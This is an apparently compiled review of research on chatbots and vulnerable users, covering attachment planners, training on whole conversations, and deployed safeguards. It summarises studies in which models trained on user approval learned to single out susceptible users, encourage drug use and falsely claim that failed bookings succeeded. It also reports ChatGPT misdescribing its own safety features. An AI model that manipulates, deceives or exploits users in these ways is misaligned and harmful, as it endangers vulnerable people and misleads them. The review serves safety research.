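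The check also assumes that one type of reply is the most protective at every stage and in every candidate model. If this is false in the candidate models, the planner might miss some safe plans, but it would not approve unsafe ones. It is more dangerous if the models are wrong about how well redirecting works for this user. Moore and colleagues report that many people in their study went through repeated crises while messaging a chatbot, and suggest that crisis-line numbers may not help everyone. A person at stage 4 may have nobody left to call and may take the suggestion as a rejection. If redirecting makes such a user worse, the planner will allow risky replies because the models wrongly predict that redirecting can reverse their effects, and it will then redirect more often as the user declines.

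In the simulation, every reply also has the pressure assigned to its type, but a real chatbot that has spent weeks endorsing a belief might write a half-hearted challenge when the planner calls for a firm one. Mehta and colleagues treat recovering from a harmful reply as a separate ability from avoiding one.

### Where the simulation's numbers come from

The simulated users become attached quickly, largely because Picano and Niyato make a user 7.4 times as likely to move up a stage after a reinforcing reply as after a neutral one. They cite Moore and colleagues' study of 391,000 messages for this figure, but in that study it is how much more likely the chatbot became to express romantic interest after the user had done so. Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats* describes the figure the same way. The planner therefore uses a measure of how chatbots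 respond to users to predict how users respond to chatbots.

The choice of factor makes a large difference. A neutral reply has a 6% chance of moving the user up a stage, so a reinforcing one has a 44% chance, before any adjustment for susceptibility. At that rate, ignoring recovery, a user would go from treating the chatbot as a tool to replacing their friends with it in about nine turns. Such a fast change is hard to reconcile with the four-week ChatGPT trial described earlier, in which average emotional dependence was still low after the first week. ChatGPT wasn't reinforcing companionship at every turn in that trial, but nine turns is only a short conversation.

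Mehta and colleagues' model estimates the chatbot's effect on the user, which is the direction needed here, although it concerns delusion instead of attachment. With their average values, one delusional message from the chatbot multiplies the odds that the user's next message is delusional by about 1.7. Even if every earlier chatbot message had been delusional, the factor would be only about 2.5. If the factor were 1.7 instead of 7.4, the same four steps would take about 40 turns.

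The recovery rate also has a weak basis. The one-in-eight chance of stepping back a stage assumes that influence persists for about eight turns. In Mehta and colleagues' revised paper, every half-life is under three turns, and a separate measure of persistence ranges from 4 to 17 messages, depending on who is influencing whom. Eight is within that second range, but so are values that would double or halve the recovery rate.

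Better numbers might make every method look safer and would probably change the planner's lead over the filters. The size of that lead depends most on whether protective replies work well or badly on real people. Mehta and colleagues call for research on how refusals and corrections affect delusional conversations. Until someone does that research, nobody can tell which of Picano and Niyato's two settings is closer to real conversations.

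### Steering a user without telling them

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot about her day every evening, and the planner estimates that she is becoming too attached. The replies become a little cooler and mention her sister more often. She doesn't know that the system estimates her attachment or chooses replies to reduce it.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) defines manipulation as covert optimisation for an objective that the user has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines it as covert steering towards a hidden objective. Neither definition requires the objective to be bad for the user, so the planner fits both if the operator does not tell users about its objective, even if that objective is kind. *The Hidden Puppet Master* treats whether manipulation is wrong as a separate question, and notes that nudging someone away from a considered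 personal choice can be good for society yet paternalistic towards that person. The planner could easily do this, because it uses the same threshold for harm for everyone. For example, it will steer a man away from a chatbot even if he has thought it over and prefers the chatbot's company to his relatives'.

One reply to the objection is that a chatbot can't avoid influencing people. A model trained to please also changes its users, and in the simulation the most pleasing replies harmed nearly all of them. Planning at least makes the operator consider those effects. This is a good reason not to assume that a chatbot without a planner is neutral, but it doesn't justify secrecy, since an operator can plan for users' welfare and still tell them about it.

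A checklist in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) calls for operators to tell users when a system's outputs are meant to influence their decisions or behaviour, but *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) argues that disclosure alone is not enough. It describes "stealth influence", in which warmth, framing and gentle repetition make a choice feel like the user's own. Because the pressure feels like care, people don't defend themselves against it. Someone who has gradually handed over their judgement may also be content, so their agreement doesn't show that they are still deciding for themselves.

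That argument is persuasive about dependent users, but it could also give an operator too much power. If contentment can be a symptom of dependence, an operator can dismiss anything the user says in favour of the relationship, and the user cannot correct a mistaken estimate of their stage. The estimate will often be mistaken, since the system in Picano and Niyato's simulation misjudged the user's stage on more than 40% of turns.

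Giving users control would address this better than a notice would. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes a system that infers people's motivations and acts on them. It suggests limiting the risk of paternalism by letting users edit what the system proposes. It also recommends explicit consent and openness about how the inferences shape the system's outputs, to guard against surveillance and covert persuasion. A companion chatbot could show the user its estimate and the reason for a suggestion, and let them choose which friend it mentions. It could still suggest calling that friend, because the user can see and refuse the suggestion, but it should not become colder without saying so, because the user can't refuse a change they haven't noticed.

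The risk of misuse is another reason to want openness. Mehta and colleagues warn that others could use methods like theirs to find vulnerable users, exploit their worst moments or prolong harmful conversations. A company that wants users to become more attached could use a planner that predicts which replies deepen attachment. The company would only have to remove the safety terms and keep the usefulness scores, and users could not easily tell that anything had changed.

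User control also has a limit, because someone who is becoming delusional or dependent may switch off the protection just when they need it. An operator could ask users, while they are well, how they would like the chatbot to respond if they seem to be in trouble. Users could still weaken those settings later, but the change would take effect only after a few days.

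## Training on whole conversations

Picano and Niyato's planner works out the later effects of a reply while the conversation is going on. A developer could instead train the chatbot on whole conversations, so that its ordinary replies already take those effects into account.

Most post-training relies on ratings of single replies rather than whole conversations. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve users' well-being, argues that such ratings favour replies that feel supportive at the time, which often means agreeing with the user. In *LLM Safety is a Multi-agent Problem*, Jaques objects that safety training treats the user as a fixed environment, although real users adapt to the chatbot.

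Even when raters see more of the earlier conversation, they still judge a reply before anyone knows what it led to. For example, Meta's method in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) learns from whether the user gave a reply a "Love" reaction, along with the reply itself, the latest message, and up to ten earlier turns.

### Credit for later effects

In multi-turn reinforcement learning, the chatbot holds many conversations with users, real or simulated, whose messages depend on its replies. Each turn gets a score, *r*, and training tries to maximise the expected total:

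*J* = E[*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …]

E means the average over the conversations the chatbot might have, and *γ* is a discount factor, as in the safety budget described earlier. A reply can't affect what came before it, so a common method credits each reply with the scores from its own turn onwards. Training makes a reply more likely if its credit is above average for that situation, and less likely if it is below.

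The man whose colleagues went to lunch without him could have two different conversations with the chatbot. In this example, each turn's score reflects both the quality of the reply and how well he is doing. In one conversation, the chatbot agrees that they left him out on purpose. He feels understood, but by the third turn he has stopped speaking to them. In the other, it asks what else could explain the lunch. He finds that less comforting, but he asks a colleague and learns that it was a misunderstanding. The scores are invented, and *γ* is 1.

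| Turn | Score, agreeing | Credit, agreeing | Score, questioning | Credit, questioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A rater who saw only the first turn would prefer the agreeing reply, by 0.9 to 0.6. Multi-turn training would favour the question, because its credit includes the better third turn. But if *γ* were 0.5, the agreeing reply would get a credit of 1.325 and the question 1.175, so training would favour agreement.

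We can't tell from one pair of conversations whether the first reply made the difference, since the colleague might just have been kind that day. Training averages out such chance events over many conversations, and long conversations contain more of them. If every turn adds the same amount of independent noise to the total, the number of conversations needed to detect one reply's effect grows in proportion to their length. Detecting it in conversations as long as Brooks's would take about 1,700 times as many examples as in three-turn ones.

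The scores in this example also depend on how the man is doing, which the system can't observe. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes collecting people's preferences over longer periods and using signs of harm in their messages, such as declining skills, to help calculate the reward. Two recent training methods avoid the problem by scoring only the text of the replies.

### Keeping up with changed instructions

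*StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) studies users who change their minds. For example, a user asks for a summary in bullet points, sets a word limit, asks for the bullets to be removed, asks about something else and then returns to the summary. The model should then follow the word limit and not use bullets. All the rules concern formatting or wording, so a program can check them exactly.

Varshney and Yadav tested Llama 3.1 8B in 240 scripted conversations of four to eight turns. The model followed 88.7% of the active rules at the first turn and 65.3% at the eighth. Some of that drop may be due to added rules, because conversations began with one or two and could later have three. When they told the model to write down the current rules before each reply, its overall rate of following them fell from 79% to 59%, and its lists were correct only 0.3% of the time.

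They then trained the model in three stages:

1. It learned from examples to list the active and withdrawn rules, and to write a reply that fitted a correct list.
2. It produced lists and replies for new conversations. Varshney and Yadav kept only the turns in which the list was exactly right and the reply followed every active rule and no withdrawn one, and trained the model on those.
3. It learned from pairs of its own replies to the same conversation. In most pairs, the worse reply followed a withdrawn rule and the better one passed every check. Training made the better reply more likely relative to the worse one.

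The table shows the results on 300 test conversations, in which six of the 18 types of rule were new to the model.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Active rules followed | Withdrawn rules still followed | Conversations without an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79.9% | 13.0% | 29.0% |
| After stage 2 | 85.3% | 24.6% | 32.7% |
| After stage 3 | 83.4% | 9.4% | 37.0% |
| Untrained, but given a correct list of active rules | 87.7% | 14.8% | 39.0% |

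After the second stage, the model wrote the correct list on 92% of turns with familiar types of rule (51% on the harder test in the table), but it followed withdrawn rules almost twice as often as before. The second stage had removed bad replies from the training data instead of including them as examples of what to avoid. The third stage included them, using only 931 pairs of good and bad replies. The third stage's improvement disappeared when Varshney and Yadav swapped the labels on half of the pairs, so the extra training alone can't explain it.

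The training also lowered the model's score on a standard test of single instructions from 72.5% to 66.0%. Averaging the trained model's parameters with the original model's recovered most of that loss, but the model then followed withdrawn rules about as often as it had before the training.

The gap between knowing an instruction and following it matters for vulnerable users too, though formatting rules are very different from safety. Suppose a man asks a chatbot to praise his theory because he is writing a play about a genius, and a week later says the play is finished and he wants an honest opinion. The model could state the new request correctly and still go on praising him. So an operator who gives a chatbot an accurate estimate of a user's condition can't assume the chatbot will act on it.

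StateWise can't teach a model how its replies affect people, because the user messages are scripted and stay the same whatever the model says.

### Training with a user that responds

Hu, Li and colleagues (*SaFeR-Steer*, 2026) trained models that read both images and text to stay safe when users try to obtain harmful help over several turns. They generated conversations of 1 to 10 turns, using 12,934 as examples of good behaviour and another 2,000 for reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, a language model acting as a tutor scored each reply for safety, usefulness and faithfulness, then wrote the next user message to exploit any weakness in that reply.

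The reward for a conversation combines its worst turn with its average:

*R* = *λ* × (lowest score) + (1 − *λ*) × (average score)

If *λ* is 0.5, a conversation with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets a reward of 0.4. A conversation that scores 0.7 on every turn has the same average but gets 0.7, so a few good replies can't fully make up for a dangerous one.

Hu and colleagues ran five conversations from each starting point and compared each conversation's reward with the average of the five. Every reply in a conversation got the same credit, so the three good replies in the example would get the same penalty as the bad one. This method is cruder than counting only later scores, and it relies even more on having many examples.

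To measure how long a model stays safe, Hu and colleagues used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive. For each turn, it divides the number of conversations that fail for the first time by the number still running, then subtracts the result from 1. It multiplies these figures together to estimate the chance of staying safe through a given turn. Suppose 10 of 100 conversations fail at the first turn, 20 others then end safely, and 7 of the remaining 70 fail at the second. The estimated chance of staying safe through both turns is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Conversations that end early without failing are included in the calculation only for the turns they lasted.

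The 7-billion-parameter model's chance of staying safe through eight turns rose from 13% to 71%. A reply counted as a failure if it scored below 2 on a safety scale from −3 to 3. Under the scoring instructions, a bare refusal scored only 0, so unhelpful refusals counted as failures along with harmful replies. When Hu and colleagues counted only negative scores as failures, the chance of reaching the tenth turn safely still rose from 9% to 80%.

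Training on whole conversations seems to have been essential. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the average safety pass rate on multi-turn tests was 13% before training, 17% after both training phases with single-turn data, and 56% after both phases with multi-turn data. Without the tutor's adaptive user messages, the multi-turn version still reached 51%, so most of the gain came from the examples of good conversations.

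Hu and colleagues generated their training and test conversations in much the same way, so their separate, independent test is more informative. In that test, training cut the rate of successful attacks from 26% to 6% in two-turn conversations, but only from 34% to 21% in eight-turn ones.

The reward still measures only the replies, though, and not their effect on the user.

### Learning to win approval

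Scoring replies by their later effects on the user can be worse than ignoring those effects if the scores come from the user's approval. Suppose the scores in the three-turn example are the man's own ratings. By the end of the agreeing conversation, he has stopped speaking to his colleagues and trusts only the chatbot, so he gives the last reply 1.0 instead of 0.1. The credit for the first agreeing reply rises from 1.8 to 2.7, which is more than the 2.2 for the question. Counting later scores now favors agreeing more strongly, because isolating him leads to better ratings.

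*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did, and that sycophancy made users trust a model more. It concludes that training on users' positive feedback could amplify sycophancy.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed in simulation that a chatbot can learn to single out susceptible users. They started with Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training, and used language models to play the users and rate its replies. The conversations covered therapy-style talks about problems such as drinking, advice about trying something harmful for the first time, political questions, and bookings that failed because of a software error. In each round, they trained the model towards its highest-rated conversations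 and away from its lowest-rated ones.

Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use and violence, agreeing with extreme political views and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. In these tests, the model could get higher ratings from every simulated user by doing harm. Williams and colleagues then made only some users in the therapy conversations susceptible. The others rewarded sound advice, and the model read a short profile of each user. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while advising everyone else appropriately. It also did this when the profiles didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible.

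The selection method may have helped such a small group have such a large effect. With their usual settings, Williams and colleagues chose the 10 highest-rated conversations out of 160 as good examples. If 2% of users were susceptible, that would be only about three of the 160, but if those three gave the highest ratings, their conversations would make up three of the 10 examples.

An operator might not notice the harmful behaviour, because the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the behaviour. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations before training, which helped in some situations. But in the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users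 out of booking.

All these conversations had only one or two turns. When Williams and colleagues tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly. They expect better long-horizon training methods to make manipulation more effective. The three-turn example shows why, but their experiments don't confirm this prediction.

### What later experiments found

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) repeated three of the four situations with 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Half of their simulated users were susceptible. They compared five replies to the same message instead of picking the extremes from many conversations, so a model could learn a harmful strategy only if it already produced something similar.

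Larger models exploited susceptible users less in the therapy conversations (the rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84) but more in the advice and political conversations (0.81 and 0.72). In one advice conversation, a 23-year-old was considering smoking to stay thin, and Llama 3.1 8B said they'd be "a fool not to try".

To explain the difference, Eshuijs and colleagues made the advice conversations more like therapy. Telling the model that it was a therapist removed the link between model size and exploitation. When they also put the user's vulnerability in the profile and removed differences in writing style, larger models looked safer, as they had in the therapy conversations. They interpret this to mean that larger models respond better to a stated vulnerability but are also better at detecting a need for approval in someone's writing and taking advantage of it.

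If a system tells a chatbot which users are vulnerable, a larger model with good safety training might use the information to be careful, while a model trained for approval might use it to choose whom to exploit. Size alone doesn't protect users, since two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training exploited susceptible therapy users about as much as the smallest chatbots did. The models' behaviour before the reinforcement learning also poorly predicted their behaviour after it.

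The problem also appears outside conversations. In one simulation in El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), training raised engagement with social media posts by 7.5% and the amount of disinformation in them by 188.6%, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

### Remedies and their costs

A developer can look for the tricks a model is learning and penalise them. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, had a language model periodically read the chatbot's replies during training and write penalties for bad habits that the reward seemed to encourage. A judge then applied the penalties to every reply. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward alone kept raising the reward score but eventually lowered results on outside tests. With the penalties, training could continue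 for longer and results on those tests improved. The gains held in multi-turn training. The method depends on the reviewing model recognising a bad habit from the text, and the booking experiment suggests that a chatbot under this kind of pressure may learn habits that are harder to spot.

Another remedy limits how much the chatbot may change the user. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) compares how a person's preferences develop with one chatbot and how they would have developed with a reference chatbot. If *D*ₜ is the difference at time *t*, the total over a chosen period must stay within a budget:

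Σ *D*ₜ ≤ *B*

A second limit caps the shift in any single step, so the chatbot can't use the whole budget at once. Since nobody can observe preferences directly, the paper suggests comparing the choices people would make in a fixed situation. For example, if a user would spend 35% of free evenings with the chatbot but only 20% with the reference version, the difference is 0.15.

This limit prevents some good influence as well as bad. If the reference chatbot would have left Brooks believing in his theory, a chatbot that talked him out of it would use more of the budget than one that said nothing. Persuading someone in a crisis to want help is also a large and rapid change. *Constructive Alignment* mainly addresses changes that leave people worse off, but limiting only those requires someone to decide what "worse off" means. The reference chatbot raises a similar problem, because the operator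 can make almost any influence look small by choosing a reference that has the same effect.

A developer could also avoid rewarding the chatbot for changing the user. The developer would calculate later scores as if the user had changed the way they would have with a reference chatbot, whatever the real chatbot did. In the example with the man's own ratings, isolating him would no longer raise the chatbot's score on the third turn, so training would give it no incentive to isolate him.

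Helping him sort out the misunderstanding would also earn nothing. If the later scores are the same whichever reply comes first, the replies differ only in their first-turn scores, and agreement wins by 0.9 to 0.6. This objective therefore removes the incentive to protect users over time as well as the incentive to manipulate them. It also doesn't prevent all exploitation, because the models in Williams and colleagues' therapy conversations learned to exploit users from ratings of single replies.

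Williams and colleagues doubt that any existing proposal is enough without unrealistic assumptions. The most promising approach may be to keep rewarding replies for their later effects but stop using approval to measure those effects. An operator could base part of the reward on questionnaires like those in the four-week ChatGPT trial, which asked about loneliness and time spent with other people. Such answers would be scarce and slow to arrive, and a chatbot could still learn to influence them. But it would be harder for a chatbot to earn a good score by isolating someone if the score included how often they saw their friends.

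### From simulated users to real ones

None of these experiments trained a chatbot through conversations with distressed people. This weakens the evidence that training can protect users more than the evidence that it can endanger them. Williams and colleagues argue that their warning holds even if most people don't behave like their simulated users, because a small minority who reward harmful replies might be enough for a chatbot to learn to give them. A developer who claims that training protects users has to show that it works for many kinds of people, including those the simulation represents badly.

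Williams and colleagues also cite a study in which training on feedback from real people led models to mislead their evaluators, although the tasks were less personal. Eshuijs and colleagues found that their simulated users rated advice replies lower when the replies referred them to a professional and higher when the replies asked them a question. Meta found a related bias in real users' "Love" reactions, which sometimes counted against refusals even when refusing was right. Real and simulated approval may therefore both discourage some protective replies, though perhaps to different degrees.

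Errors in a simulated user do more damage in training than in a test, where they only produce a misleading result. If a simulated user always calms down when the chatbot suggests calling a friend, training would teach the chatbot to suggest it at every opportunity, and someone with no friends left might hear the suggestion repeatedly. An operator can correct a wrong probability in a planner by changing one setting, but would have to train the chatbot further to remove the habit.

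A developer could reduce this risk by varying how simulated users react. Some would welcome a suggestion to call a friend, some would ignore it and some would feel rejected, so the chatbot would have to learn to notice which reaction it was getting. But the developer would still have to decide how common each reaction is and how it changes over weeks, and nobody has good figures on either for vulnerable users.

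## What deployed chatbots do, and what the law requires

Companies have had to decide how their chatbots should treat vulnerable users without having good figures on how those users react. Since 2025, OpenAI has added measures to ChatGPT that change which model replies, interrupt the user or bring in another person. The table lists the main measures in use in late 2026.

| Measure | Trigger | What happens |
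|---|---|---|
| Model switching | Signs of acute distress | A more careful model writes the reply |
| Safety summary | Earlier signs of suicide risk, self-harm or violence | A short note informs replies in later chats |
| Break reminder | A long session | A notice suggests a pause |
| Crisis referral | Suicidal thoughts | The reply gives a helpline |
| Alert to a parent or chosen contact | Signs of serious danger to the user | Another person gets a short message |
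| Human review | Plans to harm other people | Staff can ban the account or inform the police |
| ChatGPT for Teens | A stated or estimated age under 18 | Stricter replies, and controls for parents |

### Switching models and carrying warnings forward

ChatGPT has a router, a program that picks which model answers. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the router would send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models had applied the company's safety rules more consistently. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the router decides message by message, that any switch is temporary, and that ChatGPT will name the active model if asked.

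After a switch, the new model still reads the earlier conversation. Given parts of Brooks's conversation, two other companies' models continued it much as ChatGPT had, so a switch alone might not have helped him. The router also makes a new decision each time, so a user who mentions distress once and then returns to their theory may be sent back to the model that was encouraging it. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that an updated default model gave 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations, but it gave no separate figure for switching.

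In May 2026, OpenAI described safety summaries, which carry signs of danger from earlier chats into new ones. A specially trained model writes these signs down as short factual notes. ChatGPT keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's tests of risk spread over several chats, safe replies about suicide and self-harm improved by 39%. Without the starting rate, it is unclear whether that means a rise from, for example, 50% to 70% or 70% to 97%. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so a month of delusion about mathematics or a slow withdrawal from friends would probably not produce one.

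### Breaks, and reminders that the chatbot is a machine

OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025) reports that OpenAI measures success by return visits rather than session length. By that measure, a user who keeps coming back because they are dependent on the chatbot also counts as a success.

OpenAI has since published one figure on the reminders' effect. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), in nearly half of the teenagers' conversations where a reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Every chat ends eventually, so measuring the reminders' effect requires a comparison with similar chats that had no reminder. If users were equally likely to stop at any moment and had seven minutes left on average, about half would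 stop within five minutes without a reminder. Users who ended a chat may also have stayed on their phones.

The reminders may also be rare. The advocacy group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT's teen accounts before and after OpenAI launched a dedicated teen mode on 18 August 2026. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the group's report, records only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts after the launch. Both appeared in single chats of more than 150 messages, or about an hour and a half. Testers who spread close to 400 prompts over several chats in three-hour sessions saw none. The reminder seems to depend on the length of one chat, so a teenager who keeps opening new ones could talk for hours without seeing it.

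OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) also promises cues that consistently identify ChatGPT as AI. These cues correct the mistake of thinking the chatbot is a person, which few people in the known cases had made. Brooks knew he was talking to a program, and so did the medical professional who went looking for an AI version of her brother. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, it did help to warn the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic, but a cue that only identifies it as AI doesn't include that warning.

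The replies can also undermine the notice. When a tester asked ChatGPT for its favourite colour, it answered, "Probably deep blue". When a tester wrote that their other friends thought they talked to it too much, it sympathised and added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when another person was the possible danger, but rarely when the danger was the teenager's relationship with ChatGPT. In Straight Arrow News' *Why some chatbots keep talking when they’ve stopped making sense*, Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, suggests that chatbots should give people natural ways out of a conversation instead of ending every turn with another offer of help.

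### Crisis referral

ChatGPT is trained to direct people who express suicidal intent to professional help. OpenAI names the 988 line in the US, Samaritans in the UK and a directory of helplines elsewhere. Common Sense Media tested how reliably this happens for teenagers. Before the test, three child and adolescent psychiatrists judged that 201 of 390 prompts called for a crisis resource. Testers then sent those prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds, both before and after the teen mode launched.

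| Share of replies to the 201 prompts that… | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| named a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| gave any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| contained a question | nearly all | 13% |

The teen mode may not have caused these changes, since OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between July and September. The replies were about half as long, which left less room for a phone number. The clinicians who reviewed them judged much of the advice sound, and better in some areas than in the summer. For suicide and self-harm, 88% of replies gave some resource in both periods, but the share that named a hotline fell from 88% to 77%.

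Losing the questions matters more than the table suggests. One tester wrote that a friend had sent a picture of her cut, said goodbye and stopped answering. A chatbot that doesn't ask where the friend is can't tell whether to suggest a phone call or an ambulance.

ChatGPT also gave crisis resources too often. None of the 30 prompts about ADHD called for one, but 27 of the replies included one. A teenager who keeps getting a helpline number when asking about concentration may have stopped reading it by the time they need it. The chatbot's timing also varies. Chen's *Why my conversations with ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ made me very worried* describes a New York Times test in which it missed some suicide warnings before it reacted properly.

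Another of Common Sense Media's examples illustrates a danger of training on users' approval. Far into a conversation about going four days without sleep and hearing voices, ChatGPT showed the tester two replies and asked which one they preferred. If a company trains its model on such choices, people in psychotic episodes help decide how the chatbot talks to others in the same state.

### Alerts and human review

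Since May 2026, adults have been able to name someone for ChatGPT's operator to contact in an emergency. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out how it works:

1. The user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If an automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start that conversation themselves.
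3. Trained staff review the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour.
4. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact gets a short message that gives the general reason and asks them to check in. It includes no part of the chat.

The feature respects the user's choice and involves someone who already knows them, but it depends on the user having set it up while well. The user can also remove the contact at any time, and someone who comes to believe that their sister is part of a plot will probably do so. Brooks said little about harming himself, so the feature would probably not have alerted anyone during his month of delusion. OpenAI gives no figures on how many people have enrolled or what happened after an alert.

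Parents of linked teen accounts can get similar alerts, which Common Sense Media tested independently. It created more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents and had testers play teenagers who spoke openly about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder for between five minutes and an hour. No parent received an alert. Two older accounts, on which testers had discussed such subjects for weeks, produced four alerts in total, although the psychiatrists had judged 792 of the prompts sent from those accounts serious enough to need a crisis resource. Two of the alerts came before the launch, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after it. The two after the launch came within an hour, but neither gave the time of the conversation.

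Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend on an account's history and not on how serious a message is. OpenAI disputes the test, saying that alerts start working only about three hours after accounts are linked. Geo News quotes its spokesperson as saying that most of the testing may have finished before then. Common Sense Media replies that some of the accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts, but it doesn't say how many. If there were six, a system that alerted parents in a third of such cases would still have sent no alerts about 9% of the time. The older accounts also differed in more than their history, since they had been linked for weeks and at least some were paid.

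If Common Sense Media is right, the alert system may miss danger that appears in a single message, whereas a filter that reads one message at a time misses danger that builds up over many. Waiting for evidence to accumulate reduces false alarms, but it may miss a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework all year and then mentions suicide for the first time. Operators need a low alert threshold for explicit danger and a running estimate of risk for everything else.

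ChatGPT sometimes misinforms users about these systems. It told one tester, whose account had parental alerts switched on, that it wouldn't contact their parents. In Brooks's case, it described a human review that didn't exist. Adler mentions another distressed user, who died in April 2025 believing that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives. He recommends giving a chatbot an up-to-date list of its own features and testing whether it describes them honestly.

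Human reviewers also see conversations in which users plan to hurt other people, and OpenAI may refer an imminent threat to the police. In August 2025 it said it wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

### Ending the conversation, and limits for minors

In August 2025, Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end a chat in extreme cases where a user persists with abuse or harmful requests. The company told Claude not to end a chat when a user might be about to harm themselves or someone else. That exception is sensible, because ending the chat would cut off contact with that person.

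Some companies go further for minors and limit the kinds of conversation they can have. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, now has a separate service for under-18s that prohibits open-ended conversation, its head of safety engineering told CNN in a statement quoted by Straight Arrow News. Meta announced in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it prepared a new version. Google's Gemini won't take on a persona for users under 18 and has protections against emotional dependence, according to Nield's *I Analyzed the Seven Biggest AI Chatbots*.

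OpenAI kept open-ended chat for teenagers but forbade the chatbot from using romantic language or claiming to have feelings. Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT consistently refused romantic and sexual role-play when a user proposed it directly, but refused less reliably when the user only implied a relationship. For example, when asked "Are you cheating on me?", ChatGPT answered as the user's partner.

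Parents can also set Quiet Hours, during which the app won't open. This is OpenAI's firmest time limit, and it works across chats, but teenagers can get round it by changing their device's time zone. Minors who register as adults may miss all these protections. Testers used adult accounts for a week, sent about 1,000 prompts and said they were 13. ChatGPT's replies acknowledged their age, but the accounts never switched to the teen mode.

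### Periodic grounding

All these measures leave the chatbot's growing context in place. An operator could instead remind the model, every few turns, to check what it is saying against reality. Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested this periodic grounding in 2026 in *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*. They wrote nine simulated users with unsupported beliefs and ran each through a 12-turn conversation under each of three policies: periodic grounding, a single safety instruction at the start, and no intervention. Two language models, which didn't see the reminders or instructions, scored each of the 27 conversations from −1 to 4 for how far the chatbot had confirmed the user's belief.

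With periodic grounding, the average score was 0.55 points lower than with no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73). The *p*-value was 0.0078, or 4 of the 512 possible combinations of plus and minus signs for nine pairs of conversations. This means that eight of the nine simulated users got a better (lower) score with grounding, and the ninth got the same score or a slightly worse one. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly secure for these nine simulated users.

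But periodic grounding did no better than the single instruction. The difference was 0.03 points, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.18. Nine characters are too few to show that the two work equally well, and 12 turns are too few to test whether repeating the instruction helps in long conversations. An instruction at the start of a 12-turn chat stays close in the context, but in a conversation as long as Brooks's it would be thousands of turns back.

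Hiding the prompts didn't fully disguise the policies, either. A simple program could identify which of the three policies the chatbot was using from its wording in 56% of cases, compared with 33% by guessing. The judges may therefore have rewarded a cautious style as well as fewer endorsements. Liu and colleagues say the result concerns automated scores for invented users and is not evidence of clinical benefit.

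*AI-induced psychosis*, an earlier student poster by the same four researchers (Chung, Liu and colleagues), reported a larger effect. Periodic reality checks lowered GPT-4o's average score from 1.95 to 1.04, a reduction of 47%, while a single instruction lowered it to 1.38. The poster describes the scale as running from 1 to 5, but an average of 1.04 with the reported standard deviation of 1.13 is impossible on a scale that starts at 1. If the scale ran from −1 to 4, as in the later pilot, the reality checks reduced the score's distance from the bottom of the scale by about 31%. The poster's statistics also appear to count every turn as a separate observation, although the turns came from only nine conversations per policy, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

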